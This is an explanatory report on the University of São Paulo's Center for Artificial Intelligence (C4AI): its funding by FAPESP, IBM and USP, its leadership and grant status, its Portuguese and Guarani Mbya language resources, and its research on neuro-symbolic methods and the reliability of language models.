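# The Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) at the University of São Paulo

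## What is C4AI, who pays for it and who runs it?

The Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) is a research centre at the University of São Paulo (USP), a public university in Brazil's largest city. It opened in 2020 with support from IBM, the university and the São Paulo Research Foundation (FAPESP), the state's research funding agency. Its director is Fabio Cozman, a professor at USP's engineering school. According to its online profile, *Center for Artificial Intelligence*, the centre does basic and applied research on artificial intelligence (AI) and studies the technology's social and economic effects. C4AI is a general AI centre, so while some of its work bears on AI safety, mainly the research on reliable systems and on regulation, much of it is on other topics, such as speech recognition and ocean forecasting.

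Three terms come up throughout. In machine learning, a program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A language model is a machine-learning system that learns from text to predict which words come next, which lets it produce text. The large language models behind today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text. Natural language processing (NLP) is the use of computers to process written and spoken human language.

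C4AI's stated premise is that better AI requires combining machine learning with decision making and with knowledge representation and reasoning. Knowledge representation and reasoning involves putting facts and rules in a form that a program can draw conclusions from.

### From agreement to opening

FAPESP and IBM were already partners when they planned the centre. Rede Notícia reported that they signed a first agreement in March 2016 and used it to issue joint calls for individual research projects in cognitive computing and digital agriculture. ABES, the Brazilian software industry association, reported that they formalised a later agreement, for a single, long-lived centre, at the end of December. The year was evidently 2018, since the call for proposals followed in February 2019. IBM announced the plan publicly on 12 February 2019, according to Valor Econômico's *IBM partnering with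 Fapesp to research artificial intelligence* (2019).

University groups in the state had until 15 April 2019 to apply. In the call, FAPESP and IBM set out five themes: algorithms, reasoning and knowledge representation, AI in Portuguese, industrial applications, and "AI for Good". They announced on 4 October 2019 that USP had won, a few weeks later than the call had scheduled. In the selection notice, FAPESP named Cozman as principal investigator and InovaUSP, the university's innovation centre, as host. The grant began on 1 August 2020. The centre launched publicly with an online ceremony on 13 October 2020, and a training arm on USP's São Carlos campus was due to follow in February 2021.

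C4AI's research agenda has changed somewhat since it was proposed. The abstract of Cozman's proposal, in FAPESP's grant record *Center for Artificial Intelligence*, singled out oil and gas, agribusiness and health as fields of application. By its launch, the center had five initial challenges: health, the environment, food production chains, the future of work, and NLP for Brazilian Portuguese. A later FAPESP profile, *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)*, lists four research areas. The first adds Indigenous languages to the work on Portuguese, and the other three are climate and ocean prediction, conversational agents that draw on explicit knowledge, and AI's impact on society.

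### How an Applied Research Center works

C4AI receives its funding through a FAPESP scheme called Applied Research Centers, formerly Engineering Research Centers. FAPESP has described it in nearly the same way under both names. The scheme combines two earlier programmes, one for long-term research centres and one for joint projects between universities and companies. According to FAPESP's *Applied Research Centers (CPA)*, the partner company pays part of the cost, helps define the research themes, takes part in the projects and uses the results. A centre of this kind can last ten years, compared with two to five for ordinary FAPESP grants.

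The partners cover different costs, partly because the law bars FAPESP from paying salaries or administrative expenses. FAPESP can fund fellowships, equipment, consumables, travel and technical services. Under the 2019 call, IBM's money can also pay for hired researchers and top up the wages of university staff, but any equipment it buys has to stay with research institutions in São Paulo. The host university has to supply the managers, the technicians and the building.

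Under the call, the grant's principal investigator is the centre's director, and IBM nominates the deputy director, who works at the centre as a visiting researcher and oversees the collaboration with the company. The principal investigators were also expected to give the centre at least 20 hours a week.

Support depends on reviews. The centre reports every year, and FAPESP and IBM carry out broader assessments at the end of the second, fourth and seventh years. A centre that fails the first assessment gets six months of reduced support in which to close. One that fails a later assessment gets a year of reduced support in which to close or find other money. The funders' commitment ends after ten years, even if the centre passes every review.

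IBM thus had a say in the themes, the choice of USP and the continuation of funding, and an IBM scientist holds the second-highest post. FAPESP designed the scheme to work this way. IBM's influence raises few difficulties for research on Portuguese or ocean currents, but it matters more for research on AI policy, where IBM has its own interests.

### What the funders promised

Agência FAPESP published two sets of funding figures for C4AI, which differ in currency, period and how firm they are. *University of São Paulo to host the new FAPESP-IBM joint center* gives the first set, from when USP was selected. *Center for Artificial Intelligence supported by FAPESP, IBM and USP starts operating* (Alisson, 2020) gives the second, from the launch.

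| | Selection, October 2019 (ceilings) | Launch, October 2020 (announced commitments) |
|---|---|---|
| FAPESP, per year | up to US$500,000 | R$2 million |
| IBM, per year | up to US$500,000 | R$2 million |
| USP, per year | up to US$1 million | R$4 million |
| Period | up to ten years | five years |
| Total | up to US$20 million | R$40 million |

The 2019 figures are maximums. The US$20 million that appeared in headlines assumes that all three partners pay the maximum every year and that the centre passes every review. The 2020 figures are statements of what the partners would invest, so they are the better guide to the size of the centre. (The R$40 million total assumes that USP's yearly contribution runs for the same five years as the other two.)

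The commitments are also smaller in dollars than they look. R$2 million was worth close to US$500,000 in October 2019, but only about US$360,000 a year later, after the real had fallen sharply. The launch figures appear to be the original ceilings converted at the older rate.

The 2019 call is inconsistent about the funding. One clause caps the combined support from FAPESP and IBM at US$500,000 a year, but in another, each reserves that amount. Both the earlier ABES report and the selection announcement give the figure as US$500,000 from each, which is almost certainly what the partners meant.

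USP's half is largely a contribution in kind, in the form of laboratories, space, teaching staff, technicians and administrators, many of whom the university would employ anyway. Before the call opened, Luiz Nunes de Oliveira, a FAPESP coordinator, told ABES that for every two reais, one from FAPESP and one from IBM, the host institutions' people and facilities would count as two more "in accounting". So about R$4 million a year was new research money, and the R$8 million figure includes an estimate of the value of the university's support.

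These are all announcements made at or before the opening, and they don't show what the partners have paid since. No public total of actual payments has been found.

C4AI was well funded by the standards of the scheme. Its announced budget was twice the limit in another call for AI centres, which FAPESP issued with the federal science ministry and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br). That call allowed up to R$1 million a year from FAPESP and R$1 million from the company.

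### Director, deputy and committees

Fabio Cozman is C4AI's director. The centre's undated website lists him as director, and in September 2026 FAPESP's grant record listed him as principal investigator, which is the same job under the scheme's rules. Calvi (2024) also named him as director in *Innovations et défis de l’intelligence artificielle au Brésil*, an article of 11 July 2024 that introduced an interview with him. A limited search in late 2026 found no sign of a successor.

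Cozman trained as an engineer at USP and took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. He works on reasoning under uncertainty, particularly on credal networks, which extend the better-known Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with exact probabilities attached. One for medical diagnosis might put the chance of a symptom, given a disease, at 0.3. Often nobody knows the number that precisely, so a credal network allows a set of probabilities, such as those from 0.2 to 0.4, and its conclusions are also ranges. Cozman and his USP colleague Denis Mauá surveyed thirty years of work on credal networks in a paper listed among the grant's publications. Cozman's interest in combining probability with explicit structure is close to the centre's founding premise.

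The deputy director is Claudio Pinhanez, who manages a research group on conversational systems at IBM Research Brazil and has a doctorate from the MIT Media Laboratory. He already held the post when the centre launched in 2020. He helps coordinate the centre's education work and business partnerships, and FAPESP lists him as a principal researcher on the grant.

An Executive Committee manages the centre, and a Steering Committee and a Strategy Committee supervise it. Three other bodies give advice. The Industry and Society Committee connects the researchers with companies and public figures, the Diversity and Inclusion Committee deals with access to the field, and the International Advisory Board consists of researchers from outside the centre. FAPESP made the board a condition of the grant and required it to include at least two foreign scientists and meet at least once a year. Under the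 call for proposals, the board's advice does not replace the funders' own reviews.

C4AI has its headquarters at InovaUSP, on the main campus in the city of São Paulo, and a second site at USP's mathematics and computing institute in São Carlos. In its profile of the centre, FAPESP also mentions spaces in Ribeirão Preto and Piracicaba. C4AI has three institutional partners outside USP: the university centre FEI, the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) and the Aeronautics Institute of Technology (ITA). It also collaborates with an AI centre at the Federal University of Goiás and with an art and AI group at InovaUSP. Through IBM, it became the first South American member of the AI Horizons Network, the company's group of partner universities.

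The grant record lists thirteen principal researchers besides Cozman and more than eighty associates, including computer scientists, lawyers, physicians and sociologists. Most hold posts elsewhere in USP or at other institutions, so C4AI is more like a funded network with a headquarters than an institute with a large staff of its own.

### CIAAM, the other centre that Cozman directs

USP has a second AI centre with a similar name and the same director. The university created the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM) by a resolution of 22 November 2023 and attached it directly to the Rector's Office, according to CIAAM's founding documents. The rector appointed the director and deputy by ordinance on 5 December, and the bylaws followed in May 2024. The university's file on the proposal, Universidade de São Paulo (2024), uses a slightly different draft name for the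 centre and shows that the legislation committee approved the proposal before sending it to the budget committee.

C4AI exists through a research grant with outside funders, periodic reviews and an end date, while CIAAM is a permanent part of the university and continues until USP decides otherwise. It is less clear where CIAAM's operating money comes from. Its founding documents indicate that the university is its parent institution, but this doesn't establish how much USP spends on it or what it raises elsewhere. CIAAM does have access to substantial equipment. Jornal da USP reported in January 2026 that the university had installed Jairu, a new computing cluster with B200 processors, at CIAAM.

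The two centres also differ in purpose, as C4AI carries out a research programme that its funders selected, while CIAAM presents itself in *Boosting innovation in Artificial Intelligence* as a meeting place for AI research across USP. CIAAM's *AI at USP*, a list of the university's current AI projects, shows C4AI as a separate Applied Research Center alongside seven others, including a data science centre with the bank Itaú.

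C4AI and CIAAM share many of their people. CIAAM's *Our Team* lists six ordinary members of its steering committee, four of whom are also on C4AI's grant record. Fernando Osório coordinates outreach at both centres, and C4AI's executive manager, Jairo Carlos Filho, is an administrative officer at CIAAM. This overlap makes it easy to credit one centre with the other's work. It also means that much of C4AI's leadership belongs to a USP centre that does not depend on the IBM and FAPESP grant.

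### After the end of the grant

FAPESP has published two end dates for its C4AI grant. Its older profile of the centre lists a term from August 2020 to July 2025, which matches the five years announced at the launch. The grant record lists an end date of 31 July 2026. The most likely explanation is that FAPESP extended the grant by a year without updating the older profile.

The reason for the extra year is not public. It doesn't seem to be the year of reduced support that the call provides after a failed review. The fourth-year assessment was due in mid-2024, so a wind-down year after it would have ended in mid-2025, the original end date. There is also no evidence that C4AI failed an assessment. There is no record of a full second five-year term, which would have extended the grant to 2030. The listed term ends a year before the seventh-year assessment.

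As of early December 2026, the listed end date is four months past. The same limited search found no renewal, successor grant or closing statement. This is weak evidence that the centre has closed, because funders often update their databases late, research groups can continue after their grants end, and USP controls the building and pays the professors.

Other evidence of C4AI's activity is mixed. In December 2025, the programme for InCEPTE's *2nd Annual Meeting of the Thematic Project Education for the Anthropocene* listed Marcelo Finger as a current principal investigator at C4AI and coordinator of its Portuguese language group. The grant record includes an associated grant from 2026, for a logic conference, and a doctoral scholarship with a 2025 number, which would normally run well beyond July 2026. However, the archive of C4AI's public mailing list shows ten messages from the centre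 in 2023, six in 2024 and only one in 2025, a seminar invitation dated 14 February. This is weaker evidence than the scholarships, because a mailing list can lapse when the person who runs it moves on.

The grant record also lists 239 scientific publications. FAPESP compiles the list automatically by searching two bibliographic databases, Web of Science and SciELO, for papers that cite the grant number. The list can therefore include papers by researchers outside the centre's core team and papers supported mainly by other funding. One paper on the list, about using quantum neural networks to calibrate language models, cites seven FAPESP grants, including C4AI's. Another, a review of methods for simplifying networks, cites five. The search also misses papers that are outside the two databases or whose authors forgot to cite the grant number. The 239 are best read as papers that C4AI's grant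 helped to support, in some cases only slightly.

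## What has C4AI built for Portuguese and Indigenous languages?

Two of C4AI's research groups work on language. NLP2 covers written and spoken Portuguese, and ProIndL, a joint group of IBM Research and USP, covers Brazil's Indigenous languages. Their main products are corpora, collections of text or recordings that researchers prepare for study or for training models.

Portuguese has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet C4AI describes NLP2's aim as "moving Portuguese out of the low-resource language scenario". A low-resource language has little open data for building language software, however many people speak it. In 2020 Portuguese was low-resource mainly in comparison with English. *CORAA* (Candido Junior, Casanova and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 60 hours of public recordings were available for training Brazilian Portuguese speech recognisers in mid-2020. New releases brought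 the total to 574 hours by early 2021, but they contained only people reading aloud or giving prepared talks.

Annotated text was scarce too. Pardo, Duran and colleagues noted in *Porttinari* that the most popular Portuguese collection of hand-checked grammatical analyses had about 211,000 words and punctuation marks. Its best-known English counterpart, the Penn Treebank, had over 4.5 million words.

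NLP2 has three main projects: Carolina collects written text, POeTiSA annotates grammar, and TaRSila collects speech.

### Carolina: text with a known origin

Plain Portuguese text was easier to find in 2020 than annotated text. In *Building Carolina*, Finger, Paixão de Sousa and colleagues list several collections of around a billion words. But users often couldn't tell where a text came from or whether they could share it. The makers of one collection had removed ten of every 200 words to avoid copyright problems. Brazilian law protects a text from the moment it is created, so a page anyone can read online isn't automatically free to copy.

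Carolina's team of linguists and computer scientists therefore checked the rights first. They surveyed websites by type, starting with those that had open data and many files, such as court, legislature, university and wiki sites. They then downloaded the sites, extracted the text, removed duplicates and gave every text a header with details such as its origin, date, licence and type.

A text's origin, or provenance, matters for more than copyright. If a model trained on the corpus turns out to be biased, researchers can look for the texts that caused the bias. They can also check whether a document is complete. The type of text also matters because people write differently in different settings. A linguist needs to separate court rulings from social media posts, and anyone training a model needs to know if rulings make up most of the data.

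Version 1.3 of the Carolina corpus, from October 2024, has 802 million tokens in about two million texts, all written between 1970 and 2024. (A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.) Version 1.2 was slightly larger, with around 830 million tokens. The team's raw archive has 124 billion tokens, including duplicates and other material unsuitable for the corpus. Finger and colleagues planned version 2.0 for 2025, but 1.3 is the latest version with published figures.

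According to the project's website, each text in Corpus Carolina keeps its own licence, and these range from public domain to licences that restrict commercial use. A company training a commercial model would have to filter the texts by licence, which the headers make possible.

Requiring permission has also left gaps in the corpus. The team warns that version 1 is not balanced across types of text, and Finger and colleagues were still seeking the rights to many news articles when they described version 1.3.

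At least two sets of language models have been trained on Carolina. *PeLLE* (2024) introduced models trained on version 1.2 and ranked Carolina as more open than the training sets of other Portuguese models of the same kind. In *FlexQwen*, Carpi and Finger (2026) trained a model on a subset of the corpus. Both also helped build Carolina, so FlexQwen is not evidence of demand from outside the project.

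### POeTiSA: a treebank and a parser

POeTiSA's main product is Porttinari, a treebank, or corpus in which every sentence has a grammatical analysis. The name combines "Portuguese treebank" with the surname of the painter Candido Portinari. The analyses follow Universal Dependencies, an international scheme used for more than 100 languages. Each word has a part-of-speech label, and every word in a sentence except one is linked to another word, called its head, by a labelled relation.

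Lopes and Pardo (2024) illustrate the scheme in *Towards Portparser* with a sentence that begins "Esse carro foi achado no início da tarde" ("This car was found in the early afternoon"). They analyze it as follows.

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esse (this) | determiner | carro | determiner |
| carro (car) | noun | achado | subject of a passive verb |
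| foi (was) | auxiliary verb | achado | passive auxiliary |
| achado (found) | verb | none | root of the sentence |
| em (in) | preposition | início | introduces the noun |
| o (the) | determiner | início | determiner |
| início (beginning) | noun | achado | modifies the verb |
| de (of) | preposition | tarde | introduces the noun |
| a (the) | determiner | tarde | determiner |
| tarde (afternoon) | noun | início | modifies the noun |

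The eight written words take up ten rows because Portuguese merges some prepositions with articles: "no" is "em" plus "o", and "da" is "de" plus "a".

To annotate the treebank, the team first had a program draft the analyses. Ten undergraduates in language and linguistics then corrected the drafts in groups, without knowing who else had the same sentences, and an expert linguist settled the disagreements. Pardo and colleagues sent the students reports on their errors. The stronger students improved, but the weaker ones improved little, perhaps because they didn't know basic grammar, such as how to recognise the passive voice.

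Porttinari's hand-corrected news portion has 8,418 sentences and 168,080 words, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD Portuguese Porttinari*. A much larger news portion, with 3.95 million sentences and 94.4 million tokens according to PORTULAN CLARIN's *Porttinari*, has only automatic annotation. The latest release, POeTiSA's *Porttinari 3.0 (beta)*, also contains laws, court summaries, *The Little Prince*, and Twitter posts about the stock market. The release's CC BY licence allows any use, including commercial use, with credit.

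The team originally hoped to rival the Penn Treebank in size, but the hand-corrected news portion is less than 4% as large. The automatic portion is far larger than the Penn Treebank but contains whatever mistakes the software made.

That software is Portparser, a parser (a program that produces these analyses) trained on the hand-corrected sentences. The usual measure of a parser is the share of words for which it finds both the right head and the right relation. Lopes and Pardo's best model scored 94.7% on news sentences that were not in its training data, against 87.5% for the best of three existing systems.

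Part of this lead probably comes from the similarity between Portparser's training and test sentences. The other systems were trained on different corpora, including one of academic texts about oil and gas. Even models trained on only 1,473 Porttinari sentences averaged 88.8% on other sentences from the same corpus. Many of the remaining errors come from misjudging whether a phrase modifies a verb or a noun. In the example above, a parser could wrongly attach "tarde" to "achado" instead of "início".

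Universal Dependencies now distributes the hand-corrected news portion with its other treebanks. *Porttinari-base PropBank* adds labels to this portion that show who did what to whom, when and where.

### TaRSila: recorded speech

TaRSila's best-known product is CORAA ASR, a corpus of about 291 hours of transcribed audio for automatic speech recognition. C4AI built it with an AI centre in the state of Goiás, using four older academic collections and a set of TEDx talks. The speech includes interviews, lectures and informal conversation, with accents from Recife, Minas Gerais and São Paulo. Some of the Recife recordings date from the 1970s. One of the collections includes footballers talking during a match and an estate agent talking with a client.

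People checked the transcripts against the audio. The corpus has a CC BY-NC-ND licence, which rules out commercial use and the sharing of modified versions, so it is less open than Porttinari.

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in its transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "o carro foi achado ontem" ("the car was found yesterday") and the program writes "o carro foi achada", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is two out of five, or 40%.

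Candido Junior and colleagues took a model already trained on a large amount of other speech and trained it further on CORAA. The resulting model's word error rate was 24.2% on CORAA's test recordings and 20.1% on Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud. Spontaneous speech is harder to transcribe because people hesitate, repeat themselves and break off words, and there is often background noise.

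Other teams used the corpus in a public competition. The best entry had a character error rate of 10.98% (counting errors by letter instead of by word), according to the organisers' overview. Candido Junior and colleagues had reported almost the same rate, 11.02%, for their own model.

The project has since added to the collection. TaRSila's *CORAA Versions* lists 334 hours of recordings from the city of São Paulo, about 63 hours of a radio programme on books, and a set of recorded life stories. *Tagarela* (Oliveira, Gris and colleagues, 2026) lists the life stories at 365 hours. These additions bring the collection to a little over 1,000 hours, but the quality of the transcripts varies. Most of the São Paulo interviews came without manual transcripts. For the radio programme, students corrected a draft produced with Whisper, OpenAI's general speech recogniser.

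### ProIndL and Guarani Mbya

Most of Brazil's Indigenous languages could disappear by the end of this century, according to C4AI. ProIndL, led by Claudio Pinhanez of IBM and the linguist Luciana Storto of USP, has worked with communities in and around São Paulo. Its work there has focused on Guarani Mbya, a language spoken by Indigenous communities in Brazil, Paraguay and Argentina. C4AI says the group is developing tools to support students.

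No one has enough Guarani Mbya text to train a translator from scratch, so the researchers fine-tune a model already trained on large amounts of text in other languages. They train it further on a small set of Guarani Mbya sentences paired with translations, then test it on held-out pairs. The model can already write in the target language, so it mainly has to learn what the Guarani Mbya sentences mean. The weakness of this method is that the model can write a fluent sentence that captures very little of the original's meaning.

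*Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) gives several examples of errors made by a translator into English. It translated a sentence meaning "he killed three tapirs" as "he killed three of the jesus". The word for dust became "a bagel of dust", and a suggestion to take out a pig's stomach became "i will pronounce this pig".

The first of these errors worried the researchers most. They read 300 of the translator's outputs and found 14 (4.7%) with wording that may have come from biblical texts. Bible translations are often among the few texts available in both a small language and a large one, so they easily end up in training data. For Indigenous communities the problem is more serious than its frequency suggests, since C4AI lists religious instruction among the violent processes that reduced the number of speakers. An automatic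 score would not have caught the error, because the "jesus" sentence scored 61 on a measure of how closely the letters match the expected translation, while the sentence about the pig scored 24.

The researchers advised against releasing the translator widely and recommended using it only under tight control, but left the final decision to the communities concerned. This is ProIndL's clearest published rule on who controls its work. C4AI also says the group develops tools with community members and studies the ethics of doing so. Its project descriptions don't cover how a community gives or withdraws consent, or who owns the texts and recordings. These are practical questions because FAPESP has funded a technical post for acquiring and managing a dataset of Indigenous languages.

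ProIndL thus can't simply follow NLP2's practice of publishing as much as the law allows. A language belongs to a community, which may object to a tool even if every author agreed to license their work.

More recently, the researchers compared Guarani Mbya with Nheengatu, a related language whose writers and translators produced the first version of Brazil's constitution in an Indigenous language. In *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025), they suggest that grammatical differences between the two may affect how well fine-tuning works. If so, a method that works for one Indigenous language may not work for another, even a closely related one with a similar amount of text.

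### What the corpora are worth beside general models

General-purpose language models now write fluent Portuguese, and they learned it from far more text than C4AI has collected. Carolina has less than a billion tokens, while the largest models train on trillions. The treebank is also less useful now. Lopes and Pardo mention translation, text simplification and information extraction as uses for a parser, but a large language model can do all three without a separate grammatical analysis.

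In speech, the best evidence of the change is Tagarela, a corpus of 8,972 hours of podcasts that Oliveira and colleagues released in 2026. It is about thirty times the size of CORAA ASR, and four of CORAA's builders also worked on it. The Tagarela team reached this size by automating the transcription. A commercial service transcribed the first 1,000 hours, and the team used the results to train a model that transcribed the rest.

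The team then tested several recognisers on podcast recordings that people had transcribed by hand.

| Recogniser | Further training on Tagarela | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet v2 | yes | 15.2% |
| Distil-Whisper | yes | 20.0% |
| Whisper Large V3 | no | 20.9% |
| Wav2Vec Large | yes | 21.9% |
| Parakeet v3 | no | 23.3% |

These results support both sides. Whisper, with no extra training, did better than a Wav2Vec model trained on nearly 9,000 hours of Portuguese podcasts, so a strong general model can substitute for a lot of local data. However, the best system by a clear margin had received the extra training, though it had some advantage because its training data and the test came from the same podcast collection. The 24.2% from 2021 is not comparable with these figures because it comes from different recordings.

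Specialising in Portuguese seems to help with text too. When Lopes and Pardo replaced a multilingual language model inside their parser with one made for Brazilian Portuguese, the average score rose from 91.7% to 94.4%. Quadrupling the number of training sentences had produced a gain of about the same size. But this was in 2024 and involved small models, so it is weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

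The stronger argument for the corpora is that people have checked them. Tagarela's transcripts contain the errors of the systems that produced them, and 70% of its audio comes from male speakers. Testing how well a general model understands an informal conversation in Recife requires recordings of such conversations with accurate transcripts, which CORAA provides. Oliveira and colleagues also used CORAA to help train the program that separates Brazilian from European accents in Tagarela.

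Others in Brazil still see a need for local data and tests. In *Aroeira*, Lira, Cação and colleagues at the bank Itaú say they built another large corpus because high-quality Portuguese text is scarce. The Brazilian company Maritaca AI has published tests of how well language models understand the country's proverbs (2025) and literature (2026). It created the proverb test because it thought existing tests missed nuances of Portuguese language and culture.

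Larger datasets have probably superseded C4AI's Portuguese corpora for training general models, but C4AI's corpora remain useful for testing models, for linguistics, and for anyone who needs text with a documented origin and licence. They need upkeep to stay useful for these purposes, and some of the funding for that has run out. A separate FAPESP grant (listed as *EMU Collection Infrastructure*) for a public portal to the centre's data was due to end in May 2026, two months before the main grant.

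Indigenous languages lack a large supply of data for a general model to learn from. In *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa*, Duart, Fonseca and Chacón (2026) adapted Whisper to Baniwa, a language of Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela. The researchers, who include a team at the University of Brasília, had about 32 minutes of speech, mostly single words and short phrases, whereas Tagarela has more than 16,000 times as much.

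## How does C4AI try to make AI systems more reliable?

C4AI was founded on the premise that machine learning works better when combined with explicit knowledge, reasoning and decision making. This is largely a claim about reliability. A learned model is often right, but nothing guarantees that a particular answer is correct or consistent with its other answers. A program can apply an explicit rule without exception, although the rule covers far fewer situations.

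Suppose a clinic's paper form shows 7 patients on Saturday, 0 on Sunday and 7 in total. A neural network trained to read handwriting misreads the first 7 as a 1. A 1 would be a normal entry, so the digit alone doesn't reveal the mistake. But a rule that the two days must add up to the total catches it, because 1 plus 0 is not 7. The rule doesn't show which number is wrong, though, and it raises a false alarm if the clerk added incorrectly.

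The Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning (KEML) group, which Cozman leads with Sarajane Peres, works most directly on this premise. KEML wants "reasoning with formal guarantees" to get more attention. How to combine such reasoning with learning was still an open question when Cozman (2023) presented the group's work to a French audience in *Research in Knowledge-Enhanced Machine Learning at the Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)*.

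### The ocean agent and Pirá

KEML has built a conversational agent that answers questions about the "Blue Amazon", Brazil's ocean zone of about 200 nautical miles. It combines several sources of information and has both web and robot interfaces. The project also needed questions with known answers. *The BLue Amazon Brain (BLAB)* (2022) presents the resulting dataset, Pirá, as probably the first of its kind with open-ended questions in Portuguese.

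The current version, Pirá 2.0, has 2,258 sets of questions and answers in Portuguese and English. Students wrote most of them from scientific abstracts about the Brazilian coast and from two United Nations reports on the ocean. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Pirá 2.0, a Reading Comprehension Dataset about the Ocean*, defined six tasks:

- answering without any source text
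- answering with the right text supplied
- finding the right text in the collection
- finding texts and then answering from them
- recognising whether a question can have an answer
- choosing among five possible answers

For the tasks that require a written answer, they used the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

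| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, no text supplied | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| Best model, right text supplied | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4, right text supplied | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Second person, right text supplied | 54.9 | 51.7 |

The best English model when given a text was T5, a fairly small language model that the team had trained further on Pirá. It scored only 12.9 without a text, and 48.1 when a search program had to find the texts first. Access to a source therefore helped a great deal, which loosely supports C4AI's premise. But the added knowledge here is ordinary text, which the model can still misread.

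GPT-4 scored very low, and Pirozelli and colleagues found that it often replied "Unknown" or "Not enough information provided". Declining to answer may be more reliable when the model has no source, but it earns no credit under F1. When the model had been given the right text, declining was a failure. The test used one 2023 model and gave it no example answers, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

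F1 also penalises good answers that are worded differently. Asked why ocean regions with high biodiversity matter, one student listed fishing, oxygen production and coastal protection, while another wrote that they host essential life stages of widespread species. Both answers come from the text, but they have almost no words in common. This is one reason even people score only about 50.

### Do language models learn logic?

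A model that finds the right text may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can learn to reason by rules. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. An encoder-only transformer takes in a whole text at once and is typically used to classify it. Chatbots mostly use decoder-only transformers, which write one token at a time.

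The team trained 21 encoder-only models on four datasets of logic problems. Each problem consists of facts, rules and a hypothesis. In one problem, Fred is kind, green and cold, and anyone cold and kind is nice. "Fred is nice" follows, but "Fred is rough" doesn't, and the dataset labels it false.

Most models did well on the dataset they were trained on. To test whether they had learned logic in general, the researchers froze one trained model, RoBERTa-large, added a small new classifier, and trained only the classifier on each dataset. If the frozen model had learned a general skill, the classifier should have been able to use it.

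| Accuracy on | Full training on this dataset | Frozen model, no logic training | Frozen model trained on RuleTaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 64.7% | 32.9% | 40.3% |
| LogicNLI | 72.7% | 25.5% | 36.0% |
| RuleTaker | 99.8% | 50.0% | 99.4% |
| SimpleLogic | 90.8% | 61.2% | 62.9% |

RoBERTa-large learned to solve RuleTaker almost perfectly, but training on RuleTaker barely helped it with SimpleLogic, which uses a simpler kind of logic. Some of what a model learned from LogicNLI did transfer to RuleTaker, where it reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested the network layer by layer and found that accuracy rose mainly in the last layers, where models tend to store features specific to a task. They concluded that the models had mostly learned statistical patterns in each dataset.

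This is good evidence about RoBERTa-large but weaker evidence about language models in general. The classifier used only one summary of each problem, so it could have missed a skill stored elsewhere in the network. Pirozelli and colleagues tested no decoder models and said that robust reasoning might still emerge in larger ones.

### A network with rules attached

Another approach is to write the logic explicitly and use a neural network only for perception. *dPASP* (Geh, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023) introduced a programming system for this. The system is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The programmer writes the rules, and the network supplies probabilities, such as how likely an image is to show a 7.

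On the clinic's form, for example, the network might give the Saturday figure a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 7, and the Sunday figure a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 6. If the two readings are independent, the program can multiply their probabilities.

| Saturday | Sunday | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
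| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| 7 | 6 | 13 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The network's best guess is 1 and 0. But if the total is known to be 7, only the two middle rows remain possible, with a combined probability of 0.42. The chance that Saturday's figure is a 7 is then 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%, so the rule changes the network's best guess.

The same calculation can train the network. Geh and colleagues gave dPASP pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums, and it learned to recognise the individual digits. An ordinary network that predicted the sum directly struggled to get above 50% accuracy. This was a preliminary test on easy images, all the systems had the same learning settings, and longer training would probably have helped the ordinary network. NeurASP, a rival neuro-symbolic system, learned faster than dPASP at first.

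dPASP can use ranges of probabilities as well, much like the credal networks that Cozman studies. Its main weakness is scale, because the exact method goes through every combination. Two digits have 100 combinations, but ten digits have ten billion. Geh and colleagues planned faster approximate methods for later versions.

### The "Big Challenge" paper

C4AI's work closest to AI safety is a five-page paper for a Brazilian seminar on grand challenges in computing. In the paper, *A big challenge*, Cozman, Peres and colleagues (2024) called for tools to guarantee "robust and controlled behavior" in large language models. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

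According to Cozman and colleagues, researchers don't know when these models will fail or how to keep the failures within set limits. Models hallucinate, meaning they state false things as if they were true. They also fail in ways that people usually don't, for example by missing easy exam questions while getting hard ones right. Nobody can guarantee that a model will follow given rules or keep to a valid form of reasoning.

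The paper proposes several lines of work:

- **Theory.** Researchers need mathematics that explains how the models work inside, including how a model's size and structure affect its robustness.
- **Combination with explicit reasoning.** A language model can call a database or a reasoning program, or a reasoning program can call a language model. Developers can also use rules while building the network, or embed them in its numerical representations.
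- **Smaller, more modular models.** Current methods of shrinking models make them harder to understand and add no guarantees. The aim is to make models smaller and more predictable at once.
- **Verification.** Existing formal methods for checking neural networks don't generally work at large scale. Software around the model might also enforce rules or check its behaviour while it runs.
- **Evaluation.** Researchers need precise ways to state requirements, better measures and agreed test cases, such as detecting false arguments in public debate.

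Cozman and colleagues also warn that stricter control may make models slower, less flexible or less creative. They want tools that work for Brazil's laws, language and public services, partly to reduce dependence on opaque foreign systems.

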